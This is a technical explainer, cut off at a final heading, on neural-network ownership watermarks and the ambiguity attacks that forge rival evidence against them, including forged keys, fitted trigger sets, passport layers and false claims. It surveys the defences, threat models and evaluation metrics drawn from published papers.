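# Defending model watermarks against ambiguity attacks: proposed remedies and how to evaluate them

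## What a model watermark proves, and how a forged one casts doubt

A model watermark is secret evidence that the owner of a neural network places in it, during or after training, to prove ownership later. A large network takes a great deal of data, computing and skilled work to train, but it is very easy to copy, and the copy runs exactly as well as the original. In a dispute over a copy, a claimant asserts ownership, a suspect holds the disputed model, and a judge runs a check and decides. In an ambiguity attack, somebody produces rival evidence that passes the same check as the owner's, so the judge can no longer tell from the watermark who owns the model.

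### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the first method for neural networks. Their watermark is a string of bits in the weights of one convolutional layer, a layer that slides small filters over an image. They average the weights over the layer's filters, because the order of the filters is arbitrary, and write the averages as a list of numbers w. The owner's secret key is a matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, one multiplies each weight by the matching number in row j and adds up the products:

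bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

The bits read from an ordinary network are essentially random. Uchida and colleagues make them match the owner's chosen bits by adding a penalty to the training loss, which becomes E₀(w) + λE_R(w). E₀ measures errors on the network's main task, E_R grows as the bits read out differ more from the chosen ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. The key stays fixed while training adjusts the weights. A large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, so the penalty only has to steer training towards one that carries the bits. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Its test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% without a watermark, and their watermarks remained intact even after 65% of the parameters were pruned.

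Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the evidence into the network's behaviour instead. The owner trains the model to give prearranged outputs on a set of chosen inputs, called a trigger set. They used 100 abstract pictures, assigned each a random class such as "automobile", and added two of them to every batch of ordinary training images. The watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier gave the assigned label to all 100 pictures. An unmarked classifier did so for 7% of them, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give. Accuracy on normal test images was nearly the same, at 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without.

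The two methods require different access to the model. Reading bits out of the weights is a white-box check, so the judge needs the model's parameters. A trigger set allows a black-box check, which anyone can run if they can send the model inputs and see its answers, even over the internet. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a thief is unlikely to hand over the weights without litigation, so in practice a black-box check is often all an owner can run at first.

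A random 256-bit key extracts the right string from an unrelated model with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and an unrelated model matches all of a hundred random labels from ten classes with probability about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A match therefore makes it practically certain that the evidence and the model are related. But this calculation assumes that the claimant fixed the evidence before looking at the model. Someone who already has the model can choose evidence to fit it, in which case these probabilities don't apply.

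### An older problem in image watermarking

People who watermarked images faced this problem two decades before it arose for neural networks. In *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998) attacked existing techniques with counterfeit watermarks and concluded that, in certain applications, the techniques alone could not settle who owned an image. The conference version, *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997), concluded more bluntly that anyone can claim any watermarked image as long as the procedure is not standardized.

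In *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes*, Li and Chang (2004) retell the attack with two characters. Alice adds a secret watermark W_A to her original image I and publishes the result, Ĩ = I + W_A. Bob, who has only the published image, looks for a pattern W_B that the detector will find both in Ĩ and in Alice's unpublished original. He then presents Ĩ − W_B as his own original. Each can now show a judge that their mark is in the other's claimed original.

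Alice's watermark is still intact, and so is Bob's. Most research on watermarks had gone into making them hard to remove, which does not help Alice here. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja conclude in *Digital Image Watermarking* that being able to embed a mark nobody can erase does not imply being able to establish ownership. Alice needs a non-invertible scheme, one in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a finished image to a valid watermark for it.

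Craver and colleagues proposed to get one with a hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of bits that looks random, and always turns the same input into the same string. A cryptographic hash function is also one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. It is collision-resistant too, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, although such pairs must exist. Changing the input even slightly scrambles the whole output (the avalanche effect), so an attacker cannot approach a desired output by small improvements. If the rules require Alice to derive her watermark from the hash of her original, Bob has to do the same. He can no longer pick a convenient pattern and subtract it, because the subtraction changes his "original", which changes the hash and therefore the pattern.

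Adelsbach and Sadeghi's *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (2003) explains how Ramkumar and Akansu broke one of these constructions without inverting any hash. Every detector has a false-positive rate, the chance that it finds a mark nobody embedded. If that rate is one in a thousand, Bob can expect to find a mark the detector accepts after trying about a thousand legitimate candidates. The hash function makes each attempt random, but how often an attempt succeeds depends only on the detector's threshold and the length of the mark.

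Li and Chang later showed that a watermarking scheme can resist ambiguity attacks if false positives are rare enough. Their watermark is a sequence of n plus and minus ones that a secure pseudo-random generator produces from a seed of only √n bits. This allows at most 2^√n valid watermarks, which is too many to search through. They are still such a small fraction of all 2ⁿ sequences that a picture carrying a truly random mark will almost never contain a valid one by accident. If an attacker had a program that found valid watermarks in marked pictures, one could embed a sequence of unknown origin, run the program, and tell from its success whether the sequence came from the generator or was truly random. The generator's security rules this out. The proof concerns images under idealized statistics, but for networks too, a scheme's security against forgery depends on the false-positive rate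 of its check as much as on its cryptography.

### Fitting the evidence to the model

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) extended the question to neural networks. Most later work on the subject borrows from its framework, which describes an ownership scheme as four processes.

- Embedding, E, trains a network on data D and yields a marked model: E(D, T, s) = N[W, T, s]. W stands for the weights, T for a trigger set, and s = {P, B} for a key P together with a bit string B, the signature. A scheme may use T, s or both.
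- Fidelity, F, returns True if the model's accuracy A on test data stays within a margin ε of the target accuracy A₀, that is, if |A − A₀| ≤ ε.
- Verification, V, returns True if the evidence matches the model up to a permitted error. With a weight watermark the judge compares the bits that P reads out of W with B. With a trigger set the judge compares the model's answers with the arranged labels.
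- Inversion, I, starts from the finished model and produces new evidence for it: I(N[W, T, s]) = N[W, T′, s′]. It is a successful ambiguity attack if V accepts T′ or s′ and F still returns True.

A scheme is invertible if at least one such process I exists, and non-invertible if there is none.

Their Proposition 1 shows that an invert process always exists if the outcome of F does not depend on the evidence, as is the case for the methods of Uchida and Adi. In the proof, the attacker leaves the weights W unchanged and trains the evidence instead, adjusting the key or the trigger images until the detection error is as small as possible. The model then passes the fidelity test because it has not changed and its accuracy never depended on the evidence. The attack needs no training data, and it takes little compute because a key or a few dozen images contain far fewer numbers than a network does.

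A layer with three weights is enough to show how a thief can forge a watermark. Let the weights be w = (0.5, −1, 0.25) and let the watermark have three bits. The owner uses a key to extract 101 from the weights. A thief with a copy of the model writes a second key to extract 011 from the same weights.

| Bit | Owner's key row | Sum with w | Owner reads | Thief's key row | Sum with w | Thief reads |
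|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −1, 1) | 1.25 | 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 1.0 | 1 |

Both keys are valid for the same three weights, and the model's answers are unchanged because the weights are. The thief needs no skill to find the rows. They can draw a row at random and, if its sum has the wrong sign, reverse the sign of every number in it. For example, (0, −1, −1) gives 0.75, so (0, 1, 1) gives −0.75. The thief works on one bit at a time, with an even chance of success at each draw, so forging a key takes a few hundred easy steps, even though an honest random key would match the same string with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. In the network of Uchida and colleagues, each row of the 256-bit key holds 576 numbers, and each bit places only one condition on the numbers in its row.

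Fan and colleagues carried out both forgeries on their own watermarked CIFAR-10 models. For the weight watermark, they froze the weights and fitted a new key to a new 256-bit signature by the usual gradient method. All 256 bits matched after about 50 iterations and 50 seconds, 2.5% of the time needed to train the model. The values in the forged key had almost the same distribution as those in the real one. The sums before thresholding looked different, but the check uses only their signs. A thief who wanted larger sums could also get them by adding a multiple of w to each row where the bit is 1 and subtracting one where the bit is 0.

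For the trigger set, Fan and colleagues picked base images at random, assigned them random labels, and added to each image a noise pattern too faint to see. They then adjusted the noise until the frozen model gave every image its assigned label. This took about 100 seconds, 5% of the training time, and again reached 100%. Adi and colleagues had expected the random choice of images and labels to make gradient-based attacks like this extremely hard. That may well be true of recovering the owner's images, but a forger doesn't need them. Adi and colleagues' protocol also requires the owner to publish a commitment to the trigger set before any check takes place, a step that Fan and colleagues' experiment leaves out. A judge who requires proof of prior registration would reject images made after the theft.

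When Fan and colleagues retrained their marked models for other tasks, the real evidence did not outlast the forged. Both weight keys, real and forged, still matched at 100%. Both trigger sets kept fewer than half their labels, and the forged set kept slightly more than the real one, with 27.8% against 25.0% after retraining for the 100-class collection CIFAR-100 and 46.8% against 43.6% for Caltech-101. Differences of about three points may be chance, but a judge who used durability as a tie-breaker would have favored the forged trigger set in both cases.

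Lee and colleagues think a judge can break the deadlock simply by asking both parties for a working model without any watermark. Only the true owner has one, because the thief stole the marked version. This works if the owner added the watermark to a finished model and kept the earlier copy. It works much less well if the owner trained the watermark in from the first step, as Uchida and colleagues and Adi and colleagues both did in their main experiments, because no unmarked copy ever existed. Training a new one for the trial would show only that the claimant has the resources to train a model.

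Fan and colleagues also overstate Proposition 1 when they write that an invert process *always* exists. In the second step of the proof, the attacker minimizes the detection error, but nothing guarantees that the minimum will be low enough to pass. It will be for a plain weight watermark, as the toy example shows, but it may not be if the judge also checks something else about the evidence. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025), for example, requires the bit string to be the hash of the key. The model's accuracy is still independent of the key, so the premise of the proposition holds, but any change to the key that corrects one bit scrambles all the target bits. Fan and colleagues block the attack by making accuracy depend on the evidence, though restricting what counts as valid evidence can also block it.

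### Normalization layers

They found the place for it in the normalization layers that most image networks contain. Such a network carries its data in channels, one for each filter of the preceding layer, and a normalization layer keeps the numbers in each channel within a steady range. In batch normalization, the best-known kind, the layer subtracts the channel's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, both taken over a batch of training examples. It then multiplies the result by a scale factor γ and adds a bias β:

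y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Ordinary training adjusts γ and β for each channel like any other weights. After training, the layer replaces the batch's mean and variance with running averages collected during training. A variant called group normalization computes the mean and variance over groups of channels within a single example, so the rest of the batch has no influence. A layer may have only a few hundred scale factors, but each multiplies an entire channel and later layers depend on the result, so the network's accuracy collapses if the factors are wrong. Fan and colleagues exploit this with a "passport layer", which computes γ and β from a secret passport.

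### Four attacks that need separate names

Researchers disagree on what an ambiguity attack is, so a defence that stops attacks that fit one definition may not stop those that fit another.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and fits a key to its weights or trigger inputs to its behavior. Yao and colleagues call this forging and count it as successful if the counterfeit passes verification without any change to the parameters. The attacker needs little more than a copy of the model. Both parties claim the same weights, so the judge cannot learn anything by comparing their models.

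Substituting a passport is harder because the substitute, or a set of forged scale and bias factors, must pass the check and also keep the model accurate, which an arbitrary choice will not do. *CHIP* (2025) tests its passport scheme against two kinds of forger. One picks passports at random, while the other has the genuine passport and alters it to change the signature without losing accuracy. Resistance to the random forger is weak evidence of security, since someone with a stolen model can use gradient methods instead of guessing.

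In overwriting, the attacker changes the stolen model's weights to add a second watermark, whether or not the first survives. Lee and colleagues call this ownership piracy and distinguish it from ambiguity attacks, whereas *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) and *DeepTracer* (2025) both call it an "ambiguity attack". The distinction matters for interpreting the *DeepTracer* experiment, in which the attacker used a fifth of the training samples to embed a counterfeit watermark and the rest as queries for copying the model. In the final copies, the owner's trigger inputs still worked in 95% to 100% of cases. The counterfeit ones worked in 11.16%, 9.79% and 0.89%, about the rate expected from guessing on datasets with ten, ten and a hundred classes. This is a good result against overwriting, but it does not show what would happen if the attacker left the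 copy alone and fitted new trigger inputs to it. Overwriting also leaves traces that key fitting does not. Yao and colleagues argue that the owner can show a version with one watermark, while an attacker who failed to erase the original can show only a version with two.

In a false claim, the claimant is the dishonest party and nobody has stolen anything. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies accusers who craft trigger inputs against models that other people trained independently. These accusers use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Such inputs often fool other models for the same task too, so an accuser can prepare them on their own model, register them, and later use them to claim someone else's model. In the paper's experiments, these claims succeeded against every scheme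 tested and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition. Two of the schemes use fingerprints, which identify a model by traits it already has instead of an embedded mark. *FIT-Print* (2025), which also studies fingerprints, finds that even a simple one-step method of making adversarial examples is enough for some false claims.

A trustworthy timestamp exposes a thief who fits a key to a stolen model, because the thief must come after the owner. It does not help against a false accuser who registers before the victim's model exists, because the earlier date supports the accuser's claim.

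## Setting the rules: what the attacker has and what counts as winning

A defence that stops one attacker may fail against another with slightly more resources. Before choosing a defence, it helps to write down what the attacker has, what they are allowed to change, and which verdict counts as a win for them.

### What the attacker may hold

The attacker has at least a copy of the model's weights. In a passport scheme, that copy may be incomplete. In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023), the attacker lacks the scale and bias factors that come from the owner's passport, but can tell which layers are passport layers because those factors are missing.

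Many attackers also have some training data. Researchers usually limit the amount because an attacker who could train the model from scratch would have no reason to steal it, as Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*. Chen and colleagues allow at most 10% of the training set in most of their experiments, and *CHIP* allows 30%. Chen and colleagues also test attackers who instead have similar data that the owner never used.

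Some attackers have the genuine passport. A departing employee can take it, and an owner who proves ownership in public reveals it. In one of the three schemes that Fan and colleagues propose, the owner ships the passport with the model, so every customer has it.

An attacker who can change the weights has further options. Lee and colleagues think a realistic thief would first erase the owner's watermark and then add their own, so the final model carries only the thief's. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* describes a thief who expects a judge to ask both sides for an unmarked model, and so works backwards from the stolen model to a counterfeit "original", as Bob did with Alice's picture.

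In the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the false accuser needs only data with the same distribution as the victim's training data and the ability to register evidence early. The accuser does not need access to the victim's model.

The safest assumption is that all of these attackers know how the watermark works, since, as Lee and colleagues argue, any insider could leak the algorithm. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for its watermark for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Its attacker lacks only the secret key and the model as it was just before the watermark was embedded. An attacker who had that earlier model could compare it with the marked one to look for the changes the watermark made. A judge who asks the owner for an unmarked model, as Lee and colleagues propose, would therefore have to keep it confidential.

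### Attacker levels for passport schemes

Fan and colleagues test their passports against three attackers, whom they call fake₁, fake₂ and fake₃. Two later attacks need separate entries.

| Attacker | Holds | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Random passport (fake₁) | Weights | Tries arbitrary passports |
| Reverse-engineered passport (fake₂) | Weights, all training data, test data | Freezes the weights and fits scale and bias factors that restore accuracy |
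| Insider (fake₃) | The same, plus the genuine passport and signature | Moves away from the genuine passport while trying to keep accuracy |
| Leaked passport (Liu, Weng and colleagues) | Weights, some training data, the genuine passport and signature | As the insider, but also keeps the owner's signature |
| Substitute factors (Chen and colleagues) | Weights, usually at most 10% of the training data | Trains new scale and bias factors with the help of small added network blocks |

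More data does not always make an attacker stronger. Chen and colleagues' attacker has far less data than fake₂ but comes much closer to the original accuracy, because the added blocks make the search easier.

Liu, Weng and colleagues state the leaked-passport attack as an optimization problem. Let p be the genuine passport and p̃ the forged one:

minimize L(D, p̃) + E(p̃), subject to p̃ = argmax DST(p̃, p) over all p̃ in δ(p).

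L measures the model's errors on data D when it runs with the forged passport. E penalizes signature bits that the forged passport fails to reproduce. DST measures how different the two passports are, and δ(p) is the set of changes to p that the attacker may consider. The attacker wants a passport that is very different from the owner's but keeps the model accurate and yields the same signature, without changing the model.

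The penalty works channel by channel. Write ξᵢ = +1 if the signature has a 1 in position i and ξᵢ = −1 if it has a 0, and let gᵢ be the number that the weights and the passport produce for that channel. Then

E = Σᵢ max(0.1 − ξᵢgᵢ, 0).

If the bit should be 1 and gᵢ is 0.3, the penalty is zero. If gᵢ is −0.2, the sign is wrong and the penalty is 0.3. Small values of the correct sign also incur a penalty, which pushes them away from zero.

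Taken literally, the constraint means choosing the most distant passport first, which leaves nothing to minimize because the weights are frozen. In practice, the attacker balances the two goals by adding noise to the genuine passport and training that noise. Distance is measured by cosine similarity, which starts at 1 because the two passports are identical, and falls as they diverge.

Fan and colleagues had already found that an insider can pass the fidelity test with a different passport if the signature stays the same. They did not count this as a break, because the signature still identifies the owner, but Liu, Weng and colleagues count it as a successful attack. Who is right depends on what the signature contains. If it decodes to "Copyright to Alice", a forger who reproduces it supports Alice's claim. If it is a random string, it identifies neither of the two people who now hold different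 passports that produce it.

### Four measurements

The fidelity test requires the model's accuracy A, measured with the claimant's evidence in place, to be within a margin ε of a target A₀, or |A − A₀| ≤ ε. With a target of 94% and a margin of 3 percentage points, a passport that gives 92% accuracy passes and one that gives 85% fails. *CHIP* instead sets a minimum accuracy, so a passport does not fail when the model does better than expected.

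The other three measurements compare strings of bits. In a passport scheme, the judge reads one bit per channel from the signs of the scale factors, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let C be the number of bits, rᵢ the bits read with the claimant's passport, bᵢ the bits claimed, hᵢ the bits of the passport's hash, and oᵢ the owner's genuine signature. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

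- Signature match rate = (1/C) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ = bᵢ]
- Hash match rate = (1/C) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ = hᵢ]
- Bit dissimilarity rate = (1/C) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ ≠ oᵢ]

Suppose a forger presents a passport that gives 92% accuracy, and the judge reads 1101010100 from a ten-channel layer.

| String compared with 1101010100 | Bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature the forger claims | 1101010101 | 9 agree: signature match rate 90% |
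| Hash of the forger's passport | 0111000001 | 5 agree: hash match rate 50% |
| Owner's genuine signature | 1011001110 | 5 differ: bit dissimilarity rate 50% |

The forger passes the fidelity test but may fail the signature check. *CHIP* tolerates errors in fewer than 5% of the bits, and Fan and colleagues require every bit to match, so both would reject a 90% match rate. The forger could easily fix this by claiming 1101010100 instead. A high signature match rate therefore proves little if the claimant could choose the signature after reading the model. The hash match rate is harder to improve because changing the passport also changes its hash. Here it is 50%, as expected for two unrelated strings.

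Chen and colleagues treat a higher bit dissimilarity rate as a sign of a better attack, since their forger wants a signature of their own. But unrelated signatures differ in about half their bits, so a rate near 100% means that the forged signature is almost the owner's with every bit reversed. In the leaked-passport attack, the forger deliberately keeps the owner's signature, so the rate is zero.

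*CHIP* calls the signature match rate "signature detection accuracy" and the hash match rate "passport hashing accuracy". Chen and colleagues call the signature match rate "signature detection rate", and Liu, Weng and colleagues call it "watermark success rate".

### Four possible verdicts

A dispute can end in four ways:

- **Owner upheld.** The judge accepts the real owner's claim and rejects any rival.
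- **Attacker upheld.** The judge awards the model to the thief, for instance because the thief has erased the owner's watermark and added another.
- **Deadlock.** The judge cannot assign ownership, usually because both sides' evidence passes.
- **Innocent party condemned.** The judge finds that an independently trained model is a stolen copy.

A deadlock benefits the thief, who already has the model and can keep using it if the judge cannot decide. The owner, who asked the judge to act, may then have revealed a secret passport for nothing. The thief's forged evidence therefore has to pass verification but doesn't have to be better than the owner's.

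Researchers disagree on how a judge should decide when more than one ownership claim passes. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) requires the owner's watermark to survive overwriting, then uses an authorized timestamp to decide between the competing claims. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which concerns networks that process graphs, is more cautious. Its auditor returns "inconclusive" if no claim passes, if several do, or if the watermark conflicts with other evidence about the model's origin. An earlier timestamp alone is not enough, so the auditor also looks at training records, licences and release dates. This protects innocent parties, but a thief who gets a second claim accepted can force a deadlock.

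Breaking ties does not help a falsely accused defendant, because there may be no tie. The judge in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' framework checks that the trigger inputs work on both the accuser's model and the suspect's, that the accuser's commitment is valid, and that it predates any commitment by the suspect. A false accuser can pass all of these checks. The suspect may have an equally valid watermark in their own model, but it will not show up in the accuser's, so it cannot refute the claim that the suspect's model is a copy.

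A defence therefore needs at least two threat statements, because stopping one kind of attacker doesn't show that it stops the other. The first might be: "The attacker has the weights and 10% of the training data, knows the method but not the passport, and wins if the judge upholds their claim or cannot decide." The second might be: "The accuser has similar training data, registers evidence before the suspect's model exists, and wins if the judge rules against that model."

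### What the judge must fix in advance

The judge must first decide which architecture is permitted, because claimants may supply parts of the network. In *CHIP*, the claimant gives the authority a passport-aware branch, and the authority replaces the suspect's normalization layer with it. This branch contains a small two-layer network with its own weights. Unless the claimant committed to those weights earlier, a forger could train them to fit the stolen model.

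Banning extra layers would not by itself stop Chen and colleagues' attack. Their added blocks take a fixed list of scale factors as input, so once trained they always output the same list, which the attacker can present without the blocks. The rules must specify whether scale and bias factors count as evidence on their own or whether the claimant must also produce a passport that generates them.

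The test data should be new to both sides, because a forger who knows which images the judge will use can fit a passport to them. Fan and colleagues give their two stronger attackers the test set as well as the training set. The judge also needs to choose the images before seeing the evidence, so that neither party can argue for a convenient selection.

A margin chosen after seeing the attacks can always exclude those forgeries, but that is little evidence that it will exclude new ones. Fan and colleagues chose their margins this way, setting 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers. Both margins reject the reverse-engineered passports on CIFAR-10. But the best of these passports gave AlexNet 84% accuracy, against about 91% with the genuine one, and would have passed with the 20-point margin. Liu, Zhang and colleagues want the judge to set one threshold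 for all claims before receiving any. To do so, the judge would train a model and generate a trigger set for it, as an accuser would.

Finally, the judge should not run checking code that a claimant wrote for the dispute. In one fingerprinting method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues attack, the accuser supplies a small model that estimates whether given examples were in the suspect's training data. A dishonest accuser can train it to incriminate innocent models too. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* proposes that each claimant commit to the decoder, threshold and calibration procedure, along with the key, before release. Riaño and colleagues avoid a learned decoder by checking whether a unit's internal level reaches the firing threshold already in the model, which gives one bit per unit. A dishonest claimant can still pick units that happen to give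 the desired bits, so claimants must also commit to their choice of units.

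## Making accuracy depend on the owner's passport

Fan and colleagues block key fitting by making the network's accuracy depend on the claimant's evidence. In a passport layer, a secret passport determines the scale and bias factors, so a judge who inserts the wrong passport should get a network that barely works.

### From passport to scale factor

For each passport layer, the owner chooses two blocks of numbers, P_γ for the scale factors and P_β for the bias factors. Each block has the same shape as the data that the preceding convolutional layer normally receives. That layer slides its filters W over the passport exactly as it does over real data, and the network averages each filter's output into one number:

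γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β),

where ∗ stands for convolution. Each filter produces one channel, so every channel gets one scale factor and one bias. The network then multiplies the channel's real data by γ and adds β, as in any normalization layer.

Suppose the layer receives two channels of two pixels each, and one of its filters takes the first channel minus half the second. The owner's passport has (0.6, 0.2) in the first channel and (0.4, 0) in the second. The filter's output is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the first pixel and 0.2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.2 for the second. The scale factor is the average of these, 0.3. A thief who has the filter but not the passport cannot do this calculation.

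The owner trains the network with the passport in place, so the weights and the factors learn to work together. A passport can consist of random numbers between −1 and 1, but Fan and colleagues use pictures. They feed 20 pictures through a trained network of the same architecture, record the data at each passport layer, and pick one picture's data at random for each layer. Their AlexNet has three passport layers, which allows 20³ = 8,000 combinations. A thief who had the pictures and the network that processed them could try every combination, so the owner has to keep the pictures secret.

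### Writing a name into the signs

A passport made of random numbers does not identify its owner, so Fan and colleagues also encode a signature in the signs of the scale factors. They do this by adding a penalty called the sign loss to the training loss. The owner keeps the passport fixed and adjusts the weights until every scale factor has the right sign and a size of at least 0.1. The sign loss has the same form as the penalty E that the leaked-passport attacker minimizes, but the attacker adjusts a passport while the weights stay fixed.

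The last convolutional layer of their AlexNet has 256 filters and so holds 256 bits, or 32 characters at eight bits each. Fan and colleagues wrote "this is an example signature" into it. These are the factors for the first letter:

| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | −0.1113 | 0.2344 | 0.2494 | 0.4885 | −0.1021 | 0.3889 | −0.1225 | −0.3401 |
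| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The binary number 01110100 is 116, the code for "t" in ASCII, the standard numbering of characters. The network classified 90.89% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with the correct signature, compared with 91.12% for an ordinary AlexNet. A partly garbled signature reduced accuracy to between 82% and 83%, and a completely wrong one reduced it to 11.44%.

The signs are hard to change by accident. Fan and colleagues could still read almost every signature after retraining the networks for other tasks, and after removing 60% of the parameters. They suggest that a factor near zero almost switches off its channel, so training loses the momentum to carry it across zero, but they have no proof. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) shows that a deliberate attacker can make the signature almost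 unreadable by adding dummy neurons that do not affect the released model's accuracy.

### What Proposition 2 proves

Proposition 1 described schemes that are open to forgery, and Fan and colleagues' Proposition 2 is meant to show when a scheme is safe. It states that a scheme is non-invertible if two conditions hold:

- the outcome of the fidelity test depends on the evidence presented;
- with any forged passport, accuracy differs from its proper value by more than the margin ε.

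The proposition is true because a successful forgery must, by definition, pass the fidelity test, and the second condition is that no forged passport passes it. But the proposition only restates what the owner needs to establish. Experiments are needed to test whether a given network meets the second condition, and they can only show that the forgeries tried so far have failed.

Taken literally, the second condition is false for every passport layer. In the example above, a passport with (0, 0.8) in the first channel and (−0.2, 0.6) in the second also works. The filter turns it into 0.1 and 0.5, which again average 0.3. Real layers allow much more variation. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the passport for the scale factors contains 256 × 8 × 8 = 16,384 numbers but determines only 256 averages. Convolution and averaging are both linear, so anyone who knows the right scale factors can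 find infinitely many passports that produce them exactly, without changing the network's answers.

The factors don't need to be exact either. *CHIP* reports that a network with a slightly wrong passport still makes normal predictions, because convolution and averaging smooth out small differences. It also notes that the space of possible passports is large enough to contain some that differ greatly from the owner's but give the same signature and similar accuracy.

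Fan and colleagues don't count a forgery that keeps the owner's signature as a break, so they need only the narrower premise that no passport with a *different* signature keeps the network accurate. But nothing in the training ensures this. The loss rewards accuracy with the genuine passport and the correct signs, and has no term that penalizes accuracy with other passports, so any collapse in accuracy under a forged passport is a by-product.

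Two of the NeurIPS reviewers of Fan and colleagues' paper noticed this weakness in 2019. One asked how training could guarantee the second condition before anyone had set the margin, and called setting it afterwards "very ad hoc". The other predicted that an attacker who knew the method and had the data could learn a working passport while keeping the weights fixed. Chen and colleagues later did this with at most a tenth of the training data.

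### Three ways to use a passport

An owner can ship the passport with the model, so that every customer runs the network with it. This makes ownership easy to check, but it slows the model down and gives every customer what they would need for a leaked-passport attack.

Alternatively, the owner can keep the passport private. They must then train the same weights to work with two sets of factors, ordinary ones given to customers and passport-derived ones kept for disputes. In a dispute, the judge obtains the suspect's weights, inserts the owner's passport layers, reads the signature and measures the accuracy.

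The owner can also add a trigger set to a model with a private passport. If a suspect model gives the prearranged answers when queried over the internet, the owner has grounds to demand the weights and check the passport. The trigger set is still open to the forgery that Fan and colleagues demonstrated, so matching answers alone should not decide ownership.

The table gives Fan and colleagues' measurements on one graphics card. Each cell lists AlexNet first and ResNet-18 second. The percentages in the time columns are increases over a network without passports.

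| Use of the passport | Training time | Inference time | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped with the model | +27% / +18% | +9% / +13% | 90.91% / 94.62% |
| Private | +125% / +116% | 0% / +9% | 89.44% / 93.41% |
| Private, with trigger set | +153% / +127% | +6% / +10% | 89.15% / 93.26% |

Fan and colleagues measured a 9% to 10% increase in ResNet-18 inference time under the private schemes, although they describe these schemes as adding no inference overhead because customers do not compute anything from a passport. The increase may come from group normalization, which the private schemes use and which calculates its statistics afresh for each input. Switching to group normalization also lowers accuracy, from 76.25% to 72.06% for an unprotected ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Training overhead grows with the network, reaching 182% for the larger ResNet-50 with a private passport and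 191% with a trigger set as well.

Keeping the passport private also makes forgery easier. The released network contains the customers' scale and bias factors, which work well with the same weights, so a thief can look for a passport that yields those factors. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this means solving 256 linear equations in 16,384 unknowns for the scale factors, and a system of the same size for the biases. Such systems normally have infinitely many solutions. The resulting passport gives exactly the accuracy of the released model, and the thief needs no training data. The signs of the customers' factors determine its signature, which the thief can then claim as their own. None of the three attackers in Fan and colleagues' tests tries this. A judge could make the attack harder by requiring the signature to spell a name, since the thief can't choose the signs without further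 work.

### How the forgeries fared

Fan and colleagues tested 50 random passports against each network and repeated the experiments five times. The table also gives the best results of their reverse-engineering attacker.

| Accuracy with | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passport | about 91% | about 95% | about 68% | about 76% |
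| Random passport | about 10% | about 10% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Best reverse-engineered passport | 84% | 70% | at most 44% | at most 38% |

Random passports give accuracy no better than guessing among the ten or hundred classes, which rules out only an attacker who tries passports at random. The reverse-engineered passports come from a search, but a search that stops at 84% accuracy may have found the best possible factors or may have stopped short of them.

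Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 5% when the insider changed 10% of the signs, and by about 50% when the insider changed 50% of them. The passport therefore protects much better against a completely new signature than against a slightly altered one.

The 20-point margin that Fan and colleagues chose for ResNet-18 after seeing these results is wide enough that an insider's forgery can pass. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) reran the scheme on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, and the genuine passport gave 64.51% accuracy. An insider who flipped 10% of the signs got 55.73%, and one who flipped 20% got 47.73%. Both are within 20 points of the genuine result and would pass the fidelity test. At 30%, accuracy dropped to 14.51% and the forgery would fail.

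A judge who has both signatures could still tell that one claimant copied from the other, because the signatures would agree in 80% or 90% of their bits instead of about half. But the judge could not tell from this who copied from whom.

### A separate branch for the owner

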